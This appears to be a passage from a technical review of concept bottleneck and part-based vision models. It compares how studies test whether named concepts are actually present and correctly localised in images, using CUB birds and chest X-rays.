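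Isolation can also be built into the model. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes a model whose first stage selects regions and whose second stage receives only those regions. Aniraj and colleagues apply this to separate parts, which takes about twice as much computation. The masks have to be strict, because soft masks let a little information through. On chest X-rays, the part that best predicted a finding overlapped with the radiologists' outline in 76 per cent of cases when the second stage used strict masks in its forward computation, and in 28 per cent with soft masks. Tomczyk and colleagues found only a small loss of accuracy, 0.7 points on CUB for their larger model (91.9 against 92.6 per cent). It therefore looks feasible to guarantee which pixels a named concept is computed from, although this wouldn't make the concept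 labels right.

### Which models were tested for existence

Of the four, only LCBM has a test close to the concept existence metric. GPT-4o judged whether the photograph contained the ten concepts with the largest positive contributions, after concepts with negative scores were excluded. On CUB, it judged 76.6 per cent of these concepts present for LCBM, 68.2 for VLG-CBM and 44.7 for the label-free CBM. GPT-4o was instructed not to be strict and to answer "present" when unsure, so the absolute figures are generous. With CUB's human annotations and concept list instead, the figures were 62.8, 55.2 and 23.7 per cent. The models rank in the same order, which supports the comparison between them.

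Zhang and colleagues test SL-CBM by counting how many of a photograph's $k$ labelled concepts are among the $k$ highest scores. On CUB, SL-CBM achieved 83.7 per cent and the post-hoc CBM 69.4 per cent. The test is only partial, because it ranks concepts by score rather than by how much they contribute to the prediction. Correcting concepts on CUB reduced SL-CBM's errors but increased the post-hoc CBM's, which is some further evidence that SL-CBM's scores match the concepts they are named after.

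Benou and Riklin Raviv asked 25 people whether the five highest-scoring images for a concept showed it, rather than comparing the concepts in their explanations with labels. The ratings were higher than those for neurons of an ordinary ResNet-50. But the top five images can look right even if the concept appears wrongly in the explanations of many other images.

For the part-factorized model, Ramachandram relies mainly on AUC, which doesn't show how often the top-ranked concepts behind a prediction are true of the bird. CUB has the labels and part points needed to check whether each of those concepts is both true of the bird and in the right place. Counting the results would show how often a concept is in the right place but its colour is disputed, as with the bunting.
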